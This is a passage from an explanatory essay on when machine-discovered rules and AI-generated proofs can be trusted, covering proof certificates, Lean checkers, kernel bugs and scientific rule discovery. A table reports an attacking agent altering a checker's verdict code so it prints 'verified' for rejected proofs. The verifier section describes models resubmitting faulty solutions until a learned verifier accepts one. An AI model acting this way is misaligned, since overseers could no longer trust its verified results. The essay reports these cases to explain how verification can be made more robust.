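To check line 5, the checker assumes that x is false. Line 1 then makes y true, which violates line 2, so x must be true. For line 6, line 5 makes x true, so line 3 makes y true, which violates line 4. The certificate lists which lines to use and in what order, so the checker never searches and can be a very simple program.

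With this design, nobody needs to know how the solver found its answer, and it may even have used an unsound rule. A valid certificate shows that one conclusion is correct, not that the rule used to reach it is sound. For example, a solver that replaces x / x with 1 without checking that x is nonzero can still produce a valid certificate when x is 3, but the checker will reject the step when x is 0.

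The disadvantages are that checking takes time on every run and that the checker must support every kind of step the solver takes. Coverage has been the main practical problem. *LEAN-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that turns cvc5's certificates into Lean proofs. In May 2025 it handled about 200 of cvc5's 662 proof rules. For 163 of them, the researchers proved a matching theorem in Lean. Another 37 needed small programs that assemble a proof from several theorems, and five used a program that had been proved correct in Lean.

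These 200 rules were among the most common, so they covered more than you would expect from their number. Cvc5 produced 21,595 proofs for a set of standard problems, and Lean-SMT checked 15,271 of them, but 1,172 of those contained holes, which are steps that cvc5 does not properly justify. That leaves 14,099 complete proofs, or 65 percent of the total.

SMTCoq, an older tool, verifies certificates using a checker that its developers proved correct once in the proof assistant Coq. On problems without "for all" or "there exists", it was faster than Lean-SMT but completed fewer proofs, 4,178 against 4,869. The two tools work with different solvers, so the comparison isn't exact. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to SMTCoq being hard to adapt, since any change to the certificate format requires proving the whole checker correct again. SMTCoq could read certificates only from versions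 of its solver up to 2016.

### Newer coverage figures

Bodingbauer, Hajdu and colleagues (2026) rebuild proofs by Vampire, a leading automated theorem prover with around 200 inference rules, in Lean. One of their examples comes from group theory. If multiplying any element by itself gives the identity, then the order of multiplication never matters. Near the end of its proof, Vampire has two equations and derives a third:

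```
y · (x · y) = x
x · (x · y) = y
---------------
x · y = y · x
```

The conclusion isn't obvious without the right substitutions. Substituting y for x and x · y for y in the second equation gives y · (y · (x · y)) = x · y. By the first equation, the part in the outer brackets is x, so y · x = x · y. Vampire passes these substitutions to Lean, which only has to check the resulting equations.

Lean accepted 98 percent of Vampire's proofs for problems already in the simple form Vampire works with. For other problems, Lean also had to check the conversion to that form, and it accepted 85 percent. Most of the failures were timeouts. The researchers wrote dedicated methods for only a small fraction of Vampire's 200 rules and used Lean's general proof search for many of the others, so these figures don't mean they had covered nearly all the rules.

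Lean-SMT has also expanded. Mascarenhas, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of a Proof Calculus for Incremental Linearization*, added cvc5's rules for products of variables and for transcendental functions. In May 2026, Pertseva and colleagues noted that this approach still didn't cover finite fields or bit-vectors, the fixed-length words that compiler rules are about. Saccomani, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) have since dealt with finite fields in *Proof Production for Satisfiability Modulo Finite Fields*.

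In the most recent comparison, from October 2026, He, Zhang and Gupta (2026, *crush*) tried several tools on 754 statements, most of them from software verification. Lean-SMT proved 431. Their own tool, crush, proved 693, with every proof checked by Lean's kernel. When they let crush accept the solver's results without a checked proof, the total rose to 709, only 16 more.

A solver's answer can be useful even without a full certificate. With certificates alone, crush would have gotten only 241 proofs, because cvc5 often couldn't write a certificate in the format crush reads. In many of the remaining cases, crush took only the solver's list of relevant assumptions and had Lean search for a proof from those.

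### Combining the two designs

A checker can accept certificates that use a table of rules, each proved once. In *Keel*, Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) built one for the core of the Linux operating system, which lets users load small programs after checking that they are safe. The built-in check is imprecise and can reject safe programs. Suppose a program writes two records into an 800-byte space, with the second starting where the first ended and limited to the bytes that remain. The built-in check tracks only that the second record starts somewhere from 0 to 800 and is at most 800 bytes long, so it calculates that the record could end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program. A 33-step certificate from the solver cvc5 shows that the maximum length is 800 minus the starting point, so the record can't go past byte 800.

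Anyone can submit a certificate, so a faulty checker would be a security hole. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in an earlier checker. Some of its rewrite rules were unsound, and some steps accepted the submitted conclusion without checking it. A forged certificate could have let an unsafe program into the operating system.

Keel replaces that checker with one proved correct in Lean. It stores its rewrite rules as data, and a general theorem shows that applying any sound rule is safe. To add a discovered rule, a developer only has to prove that rule sound, since the proof about the checker stays the same. Keel accepted every valid certificate that the old checker accepted, plus 16 that the old one wrongly rejected, and it was 1.3 times as fast.

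### A library of proved theorems

A program can also avoid unsound rules by building every discovery from steps that are already known to be sound. In June 2026, Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, described a program that starts with only modus ponens and three axiom patterns:

```
A → (B → A)
(A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
(not A → not B) → (B → A)
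```

Even simple theorems take some work. This is the program's proof of A → A, written out as a list:

```
1. (A → ((B → A) → A)) → ((A → (B → A)) → (A → A))    second axiom
2. A → ((B → A) → A)                                   first axiom
3. (A → (B → A)) → (A → A)                             modus ponens on 1, 2
4. A → (B → A)                                         first axiom
5. A → A                                               modus ponens on 3, 4
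```

The program begins by combining axioms at random. Whenever an attempt produces a single formula, that formula is a theorem and the steps so far are its proof, even if the program was trying to prove something else. A neural network learns from these proofs to choose the next step towards a given goal. After each round, the program adds some theorems to a library so later proofs can use them in one step. It picks theorems that aren't special cases of others and that the network has trouble proving again.

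After six rounds, the program had found tens of thousands of theorems and put 38 of them in its library, including "not A → (A → B)", the principle of explosion. The theorems it found included 30 percent of a set of 30 textbook problems. GPT-5, now an older language model, proved about 23 percent of the set with one attempt at each problem, and it did better when the researchers gave it the library.

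As with ENIGMA, bad choices by the neural network can only waste time. Library theorems are derivable, and the program stores each one with its original proof. A bug in the code that matches formulas for modus ponens could still let a false theorem through, but a separate program could catch that by rechecking the stored proofs.

This kind of safety limits the program to discovering rules that already follow from the three axioms, so it could never learn a rule about soybean diseases. The researchers also tested it only on propositional logic, where a truth table can show whether a formula is valid, as long as the formula isn't too large.

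### Checkers that prove their own extensions

Proofs made only of primitive steps can become impractically long. In 1979 Martin Davis and Jacob Schwartz proposed a way to add new rules to a proof checker. Before adding a rule, the user proves in the existing system that anything the rule can derive also has a proof without it. The rule then shortens proofs without making any new theorems provable.

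Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis built in the 2000s, applies this idea to whole checkers. It starts with a small checker that accepts only primitive steps. The user writes a more powerful one and proves this statement with the checker currently in use:

```
If the new checker accepts a proof of F,
then F has a proof that the original checker accepts.
```

Milawa then switches to the new checker. Davis repeated this several times, until the program accepted large steps that would otherwise have taken an enormous number of primitive ones.

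A proof that the new checker accepts only true statements would be more reassuring, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is an obstacle. It implies that a consistent proof system with basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. If such a system could prove that all its theorems are true, it could also prove that 0 = 1 is not among them, and so that it is consistent. Milawa's condition avoids the problem by comparing one checker with another, but it doesn't show that the original checker is sound.

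Consistency alone isn't enough to make the switch safe. Suppose we add the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" to ordinary arithmetic. If arithmetic is consistent, the new system is too, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. But the new system proves that 0 = 1 has a proof, and therefore that every statement has one, so a checker that accepts everything would meet Milawa's condition. For the switch to be safe, the original system must also prove only true statements about which proofs exist.

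If a reasoning system is consistent, some kinds of conclusions it proves must be true. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains this for proofs that a program never does anything unsafe. If such a claim were false, the program would fail on a specific input, and the system could confirm the failure by calculation. It would then prove both the claim and its opposite, which a consistent system cannot do. The same argument covers a rewrite rule on whole numbers when both sides can be calculated, since a single counterexample would refute it.

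Another way around Gödel's theorem is to prove a system sound using a stronger one. Magnus Myreen and Jared Davis later used the proof assistant HOL4 to prove Milawa sound, including the machine code that runs it. That proof depends on HOL4, which can't prove its own consistency either.

### What remains in the trusted base

Every design requires some trust, though Philipp's project required less than most. AI agents wrote checkers for several kinds of solver and proofs that the checkers are correct, and no person reviewed the code. The project certified all 3,726 solver answers used in verifying its main checkers and 17 example programs. Its trusted base still included the proof assistant's kernel, compilers, the programs that read the input, the code that prints the verdict, and the formal specifications.

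Nearly every part of such a chain has failed at least once. Philipp documents the first four failures below, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) documents the fifth.

| Part | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Solver | Z3 reported that no set B drawn from 0, 1, 2 and 3 contains 0 and gives four members when combined with itself. The full set does. |
| Certificate checker | Drat-trim read "010" as 8, so it took "variable 8 is true and variable 10 is false" for a contradiction. |
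| Input reader | The solver Sundance ignored commands that withdraw assumptions. It wrote a valid proof, but for a different problem. |
| Output | An attacking agent changed the code that prints a checker's verdict, so that it could print "verified" for a rejected proof. The changed program still passed verification. |
| Compiler | Lean has an option that trusts compiled code instead of having the kernel check each step. Compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements. |

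Lean's kernel has failed too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in which Lean detected no gaps. The conjecture says that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, always leads to 1. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by the forum user skybrian, quotes the developers' explanation that the proof exploited a bug in the kernel. The developers published a fix within an hour of receiving a minimal example.

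One common defence is to run a second, independently written checker. According to the release notes for the fix (Lean, 2026), the external checker nanoda didn't have this bug. But it had recently had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Independent checkers are unlikely to share an accidental bug, but someone looking for bugs can combine different ones. In September, Lean (2026) fixed three more soundness problems that adversarial testing with AI had found.

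A chain of proofs can be perfect and still prove the wrong statement. The manual for cvc5's *Proof format* warns that its certificates treat some operators differently from the official standard. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise statistical learning theory, AI wrote three false statements that survived several rounds of its own review. The AI kept failing to prove them, and people eventually found counterexamples. Those failures were a useful warning, which would be missing if a statement were provable but not the one intended.

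### Reasoning in prose

Language models often reason in ordinary sentences, which no proof kernel can check. Some researchers therefore train a second model, a verifier, to read a solution step by step and identify the first faulty step. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) work out what such a verifier can guarantee.

In the simplest case, the learner has a finite list of possible verifiers, one of which is perfect. It sees labelled solutions and picks any verifier that makes no mistakes on them. To be wrong on at most a share ε of new solutions, except with probability δ, it needs this many examples:

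```
(1 / ε) × (ln(number of possible verifiers) + ln(1 / δ))
```

For a million possible verifiers, an error rate of 1 percent and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives about 1,700 labelled solutions. The same calculation applies to a million candidate rewrite rules that have to pass random tests. For a neural network with a billion 16-bit weights, the formula would give about a trillion examples. Such networks may do much better in practice, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

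The guarantee also covers only solutions like those in the training data. A language model that learns which step the verifier rejected can rewrite that step and resubmit the solution until it passes. If a verifier wrongly accepts one faulty solution in a hundred and its errors are independent, a model that submits a hundred faulty solutions will get at least one accepted 63 percent of the time. A model that learns from the rejections could succeed more often.

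Balcan and colleagues also study stricter verifiers that can withstand repeated attempts. One method starts with a list of possible verifiers and accepts a solution only if every verifier that fits the training data accepts it. If the list includes a perfect verifier, that verifier always fits the data, so no faulty solution can pass, however many times a model tries. The guarantee on how many correct solutions the method accepts is still statistical. In the worst case, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of possible verifiers rather than to its logarithm, so a list of a million can require a very large number of examples. For reasoning in ordinary language, nobody knows how to write a list that is certain to include a perfect verifier.

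## Trusting discovered rules in scientific work

Scientists have relied on machine-discovered rules since the 1970s, mostly in subjects where nobody could prove them. Chemists, for example, can't usually calculate how a large molecule will break apart, so they judge a rule about it by how well it predicts measurements. Whether they are justified in relying on the rule depends on how they checked it.

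### Rules about molecules

A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into charged fragments and records the fragments' masses. Meta-DENDRAL, which Bruce Buchanan and colleagues built at Stanford University, learned rules about which bonds break. It started from molecules with known structures. For each molecule, it listed the ways it could break and marked those that would produce a recorded mass. It then looked for arrangements of atoms that kept occurring around the broken bonds, and wrote rules of the form "if a molecule contains this arrangement, this bond breaks". Finally, it narrowed rules that predicted fragments missing from the spectra and dropped rules that explained nothing new.

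The researchers first tried the program on amines and estrogenic steroids, and it rediscovered the rules specialists already had for both. It then found rules for three families of ketoandrostanes, another type of steroid, for which nobody had published any. The researchers reported these new rules in a chemistry journal in 1976. Rediscovering known rules is good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence for any particular new rule.

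In 1996 Ross King and colleagues used Progol, an inductive logic programming system, to learn which nitro compounds cause genetic mutations. They had test results for 230 compounds, 42 of which earlier researchers had set aside because standard statistical models couldn't handle them. On the other 188, Progol's rules were as accurate as the best statistical models. On the 42, they were significantly more accurate than regression or a neural network, because Progol had found a structural warning sign by itself.

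Forty-two compounds is a small sample. By the 3/n formula, a rule that made no errors on 42 new compounds could still plausibly fail 7 percent of the time. Drug regulators now accept predictions based on structural warning signs, but the international guideline ICH M7 asks for two complementary methods, one based on expert rules and one statistical, when a company predicts whether an impurity could cause mutations.

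### Formulas that follow from a theory

In physics, a formula that fits the data may also follow from an accepted theory. In 2023 Cristina Cornelio and colleagues described AI-Descartes, a program that tests whether a formula does. It searches for short formulas that fit a set of measurements, then gives each one to a theorem prover along with the background theory, written as axioms. If the prover can't derive a formula, the program estimates how far the formula's values are from those the theory implies.

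One of the three known laws they tried was Langmuir's, about how much gas sticks to a surface. The theory assumes that the surface has a fixed number of sites, S, of which q are occupied. Gas sticks at a rate proportional to the pressure p and the number of free sites, and leaves at a rate proportional to q. When the two rates balance:

```
a × p × (S − q)  =  d × q
              q  =  S × a × p / (a × p + d)
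```

A fitted formula such as q = p / (b × p + c) has the same shape, so it follows from the theory for suitable values of b and c. A logarithm might fit the measurements equally well over a narrow range of pressures, but it grows without limit, while in the theory, the number of occupied sites cannot exceed S.

Another of the laws was Kepler's third, which relates a planet's orbital period to its distance from the sun. In Newton's theory, the period also depends on the combined mass of the two bodies. Jupiter has less than a thousandth of the sun's mass, so a formula that ignores the planet's mass is off by only about 0.05 percent for Jupiter. For two stars of equal mass, a formula that includes only one star's mass gives a period 41 percent too long. Comparing the formula with the theory reveals this mistake before anyone has observed a double star.

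The comparison can also mislead if the theory is wrong. Mercury's orbit slowly rotates, and general relativity explains 43 arcseconds per century of this rotation that Newton's theory can't. A program that accepted only formulas derivable from Newton's theory would have rejected the correct formula for this rotation.

### Rules in biomedicine

Biologists have fewer theories to derive rules from, so they usually test a rule's predictions in a laboratory. In 2024 Saatviga Sudhahar and colleagues used rules learned from a knowledge graph to look for drugs for fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability. A typical rule suggests a drug for a disease if the drug acts on a gene linked to that disease. Each match gives a chain of facts from drug to disease, but many chains have no biological relevance, so the researchers built an automatic filter. It removed 85 percent of the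 chains in a case study of cystic fibrosis and 95 percent in one of Parkinson's disease.

For two of the suggested drugs, sulindac and ibudilast, the chains agreed well with changes in gene activity from preclinical experiments. This agreement supports the proposed explanation of how those two drugs act. It doesn't show that either drug helps patients, or that the rules would be correct for other drugs.

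In 2025 Daniel Brunnsåker, Ross King and colleagues described a system that learns logical patterns from data about yeast, uses language models to turn them into hypotheses, and tests the hypotheses on automated cell cultures. In one test, glutamate strengthened the growth-slowing effect of spermine. Such an experiment can confirm a prediction for yeast under the conditions tested, but the pattern that suggested it may still fail elsewhere.

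### The Riemann hypothesis

Checking is strongest in mathematics, where a proof covers cases that nobody has examined. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is an if-then rule about the zeta function, whose zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur:

```
the real part of s is 1/2   if   s is a nontrivial zero of the zeta function
```

By 2021 computers had confirmed the Riemann hypothesis for more than 12 trillion zeros of the zeta function. Mathematicians still had good reason to want a proof. The Mertens conjecture, a related claim about whole numbers, had also held for every number anyone had tried when Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985.

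Levent Alpöge released the Lean proof on November 20, 2026, without a conventional paper. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) describes a four-page note in which Alpöge dismissed a 250,000-page draft as "slop". He later admitted that this number was a joke and that the draft ran to about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

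The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, without anyone having to read the draft, after confirming four things. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the 17 million lines and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers had accepted the proof. The checkers ran on an export without executable code, in case the original files contained malicious code.

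Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written checker accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the results rely on.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. They also posted a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein ran six checkers on the shorter version, and all accepted it.

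In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) concludes that the proof could be wrong only if every checker had an unnoticed bug. Some people had worried that an AI system might look for such a bug instead of a proof. Breitner reports that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless someone asked it to.

The proof also makes older work more useful. Hundreds of papers and books explore what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Together with the proof, every correct theorem of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then X" now proves X by modus ponens.

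### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 was harder to judge. It consisted of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). Some of these revisions repaired proofs or corrected the statements of theorems.

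About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn ones did. We would expect this if Lean catches sign errors, but it is weak evidence because all three withdrawals came from one mistake. A mistake in a randomly chosen manuscript would have had a 55 percent chance of being in one without Lean code.

Lean code doesn't necessarily prove the result in the paper's title either. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announced a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the main theorems, only that it accompanied the papers.

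### What a checker leaves to people

Even after a proof passes, people still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended. Xena's example is a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
for all natural numbers a, b, c and n,
aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ   if   n ≥ 3
```

Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 is a counterexample. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, though nobody could prove it.

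A specialist can spot that mistake in two lines of code, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups. Xena knew of nobody who had carefully checked the definitions of these groups, and considered the existence of a proof the best evidence that the definitions were right.

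A completed proof is some evidence that its definitions are right, because a wrong definition would often make the theorem false. If the definition of one exceptional group described some other group instead, the list of finite simple groups would be missing an entry and nobody could prove it complete. But some mistakes make a theorem easier to prove. If the definition of "simple group" excluded a difficult family, the proof would still work, but it would cover fewer groups than readers thought.

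Most of this difficulty doesn't arise for the Riemann hypothesis, because people wrote and vetted the statement long before any proof. A discovered rule has no such history, so if a program writes both the rule and its formal version, someone still has to work out what the rule means.

Running the checks may also require expensive equipment. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The check succeeded after Anthropic, which wanted the result confirmed, lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

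### Proofs that nobody understands

A correct proof can leave its readers with no idea why the theorem is true. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof with the help of several AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 further claims in classical terms but doesn't fully prove any of them, so readers still have to take part of the argument from the Lean code.

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable. They point to incorrect proofs that gave mathematicians important ideas. They also discuss the philosopher Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about an oracle that correctly answers any mathematical question. Rav thought such an oracle would doom mathematics, because mathematicians invent most of their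 methods and concepts while looking for proofs.

Current AI systems provide more than Rav's oracle because they also write out arguments that people can study. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) acknowledges this but predicts that the number of certified proofs will grow much faster than anyone's understanding of them. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics but warns that rushing it could do lasting damage.

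A scientist can apply a theorem about primes knowing only that it is true, but adapting a rule to a new situation requires knowing why it works. For example, the rounding argument for one of Newcomb's discovered Halide rules shows exactly how far the rule's side condition could be relaxed, which a solver's result for that rule does not show.

### Can anyone know a result that nobody can survey?

Some philosophers doubt that a result counts as known at all if nobody can follow its proof. The debate began with the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, with a computer checking more cases than anyone could check by hand. A strict version of the objection has three premises:

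1. Nobody knows a mathematical result unless someone has a proof of it.
2. An argument is a proof only if a person can survey it, which means going through it and seeing that each step follows.
3. Nobody can survey the computer's part of the argument.

Together, these premises imply that nobody knows the result. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko, whose 1979 paper started the debate, accepted the second and third premises but not this conclusion. Lecture slides titled *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* quote his view that mathematicians can know the theorem "only a posteriori", meaning from experience. On this view, the computer is an instrument, and the theorem is as uncertain as the instrument's readings. Other philosophers turned to Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments, which Secco and Pereira (2017) use to argue that some of the supposed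 problems disappear.

The second premise is hard to defend in its strict form. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups covers thousands of pages by about a hundred mathematicians, and few people, if any, have gone through all of it. The premise also makes knowledge depend on how a proof is written. At one line a minute for 40 hours a week, a person would need about 136 years to read the first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis and about seven months to read the short one. If the premise is right, the hypothesis may have become knowable on November 25, when the short version appeared, even though no person had gone through it and only six checkers had.

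De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, give a better reason to care about surveying. A reader who can follow a proof doesn't have to take anyone's word for the result. Someone who reruns Lean still has to trust the software, though not Alpöge. De Toffoli and Duede are right that this is a loss. But the result can still be known, since they also point out that ordinary proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes that readers miss.

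### Relying on a source

The philosopher Tyler Burge defends relying on sources one hasn't checked. Applied to a proof checker, the argument is roughly this:

1. People are entitled to accept what a source presents as true if they understand it and have no stronger reason for doubt.
2. They don't need evidence that the source is reliable to have this entitlement.
3. A computer program that people built to reason correctly can be such a source.
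4. The checker presents the theorem as proved, and nobody has a strong reason for doubt.

People are therefore entitled to accept the theorem without surveying the proof. The second premise rests on Burge's distinction between justification, which involves reasons a person can cite, and entitlement, which doesn't require the person to cite any (*Cognition through Understanding*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). Burge originally had human speakers in mind and later extended the account to computer-aided proof (*Tyler Burge*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

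Philosophers who follow David Hume reject the second premise and want evidence about a source before they trust it. The first premise also depends on the source being rational. *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) describes the source's rationality as a default assumption that experience can overturn. Experience has arguably already overturned it for language models. In Pal and colleagues' test, the models proposed some unsound rules even though they were told not to, and a model's writing style doesn't show which rules are false.

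### Relying on a process

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek's 2018 paper on computer simulations has two main premises: people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that is usually right, and they can judge whether a process is reliable without following its every step. Durán and Formanek propose four kinds of evidence for reliability: formal verification and comparison with known results, robustness when the details change, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

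Lean does well on most of these. The con-leche checker has a proof of its own correctness, and checkers written in different programming languages agreed about the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement experts had vetted. Lean's record is weaker, because people found several bugs in its kernel in 2026. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one response, a single command that now rechecks a proof with several kernels.

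A common objection to this approach is that every result can be attributed to many processes, each with a different reliability. For AMIE's rule that people share the citizenship of those they influenced, the process could be "AMIE", "a rule with 52 percent confidence" or "this particular rule". The best choice is usually the narrowest description for which there is enough evidence. Here that is "this particular rule", which was nearly always wrong on new cases.

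### A proved rule and a 75 percent rule

These arguments lead to very different conclusions about the Riemann hypothesis and the citizenship rule, which had a PCA confidence of 75 percent in the example with 100 people.

| Ground for trust | Riemann hypothesis | Citizenship rule |
|---|---|---|
| A person can survey the evidence | no, at least for the original 17 million lines | yes, in an afternoon |
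| A source presents it as true | entitled to believe it, once independent checks have answered doubts about Lean's kernel | entitled to believe the count of 60 matches and 20 mismatches, but not each prediction |
| A reliable process produced it | yes | no, if the output is "Tolkien was South African"; perhaps, if the output is "three chances in four" |

Anyone can survey the records of 100 people, but they learn only how often the rule matched those records. A defender of surveyability can reply that it was only ever a requirement for proofs. That is fair, but then surveyability gives no guidance on most discovered rules in science.

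Burge's account handles the citizenship rule better, because a score of 75 percent is a reason to doubt any single prediction. Of the two, only Durán and Formanek's approach helps decide whether 75 percent is the right figure, because it specifies what to look for next. PCA confidence can be far off, so a scientist should check a random sample of new predictions and count how many are right before using the figure.

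If the 75 percent figure also applies to new predictions, about 250 out of 1,000 will be wrong. An archivist could reasonably use the rule to decide which records to look for first, because a wrong guess wastes only a little time, but a passport office couldn't use it to decide who is a citizen.

### When the cases change

A rule's success rate can fall even if nothing about the individual cases has changed. Suppose the citizenship rule is right for 90 percent of people born to citizens and for 40 percent of people born to recent immigrants. If 70 percent of the recorded people belong to the first group, the rule is right 75 percent of the time. In a city where only 30 percent do, it is right 55 percent of the time:

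```
records:   0.7 × 90%  +  0.3 × 40%   =   75%
city:      0.3 × 90%  +  0.7 × 40%   =   55%
```

Meta-DENDRAL's rules could fail in the same way if a chemist applied them to a different class of steroid. Testing on held-back data from the original source won't reveal the problem, since that data has the same mixture of cases as the data used to find the rules. Reporting the success rate for each group lets users recalculate the overall rate for their own mixture.

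A proved rule stays correct when the mix of inputs changes, because the proof covers every input. The rule can still fail if the meaning of its symbols changes, as some Halide rules did when the developers redefined division by zero.

### Rules that repeat a bias in the record

In the 1990s researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A program that learned rules from past cases found that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Rich Caruana and colleagues explained in 2015 that because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, hospitals often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment reduced their risk.

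The rule was an accurate summary of the records. A hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that made the rule accurate. More records of the same kind would only have made the rule look better. Doctors caught the mistake because they could read the rule and knew how hospitals treated asthma. The researchers also had a more accurate neural network, but decided not to use it on patients, partly because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

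Uneven research can bias knowledge graphs. Biologists study some genes far more than others, so those genes have more recorded links to diseases. A rule that suggests drugs through well-connected genes may have high support mainly because researchers have studied those genes more. To test this, researchers can compare the rule's predictions with those of a simple program that always picks the best-studied gene. If the rule does no better, it probably captures little about disease.

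### Credit and responsibility

When a program finds a rule, it may be unclear who deserves credit and who is responsible for mistakes. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, assigns both to people. Human authors remain responsible for the correctness of published results and for citing earlier work. They should disclose the tools they used and try to find the sources of a program's ideas, because AI models often fail to cite the work they draw on. If they can't trace a source, they should say so in the publication.

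This rule assigns responsibility sensibly, since a program can't publicly correct its mistakes or lose its reputation, but it is harder to follow when one organisation releases hundreds of results at once. According to 金融界, an association of professional mathematicians responded to OpenAI's release by objecting that nobody had asked for the work and urging colleagues to stop working with the company. OpenAI replied that it welcomed scrutiny and would correct or withdraw faulty papers. It did so quickly for the sign error, but outsiders still had to do much of the checking of the remaining manuscripts.

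Whoever decides to publish or use a discovered rule should probably be responsible for it. A researcher who releases 4,000 rules labeled as candidates has not claimed that they are sound, but a developer who puts one of them into a compiler is making that claim and should have checked the rule first.

### What to publish with a discovered rule

The Leiden Declaration suggests that mathematical organisations could require human descriptions of the central arguments in machine-made results, and formal verification where appropriate. Rules learned from data need further information, because their reliability depends on where the data came from. This table shows what a report could include for the citizenship rule and for the compiler rule that replaces multiplication by a power of two with a shift:

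| What to publish | Shift rule | Citizenship rule |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rule and meaning of its terms | word lengths, definition of a shift, and the condition that C is a power of two | countries and dates covered, and whether dual citizenship counts |
| What it should be true of | every input the compiler may meet | people in the world, including those missing from the store |
| How the program found it | program, version and number of candidates tried | the same, plus the source and date of the facts |
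| Evidence | formal statement in a short separate file, proof, axioms, and names and versions of the checkers | 60 matches, 20 mismatches and 20 blanks, plus results on new people for each group |
| Known failures | unsound if it copies the mark that the result fits in a signed word | Tolkien, and emigrants generally |
| Person responsible | whoever added it to the compiler | whoever released it for use |

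Readers need the number of candidate rules to judge whether a rule could have passed its tests by luck. They also need the raw counts so they can calculate either kind of confidence, because "75 percent" alone doesn't show the 20 blanks. Results that a solver couldn't settle should be labeled undecided, since readers may otherwise assume that a rule with no known counterexample has been proved.

A report should also include a short explanation of why the rule works, or state that nobody knows. Trying to explain the asthma rule would have exposed the problem.

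Finally, publishers should keep a list of the results that depend on each rule. OpenAI could withdraw the two dependent manuscripts along with the faulty one because it knew they used the same construction. Once a rule has spread to other people's databases and compilers, its authors can warn those users only if someone has recorded who they are.
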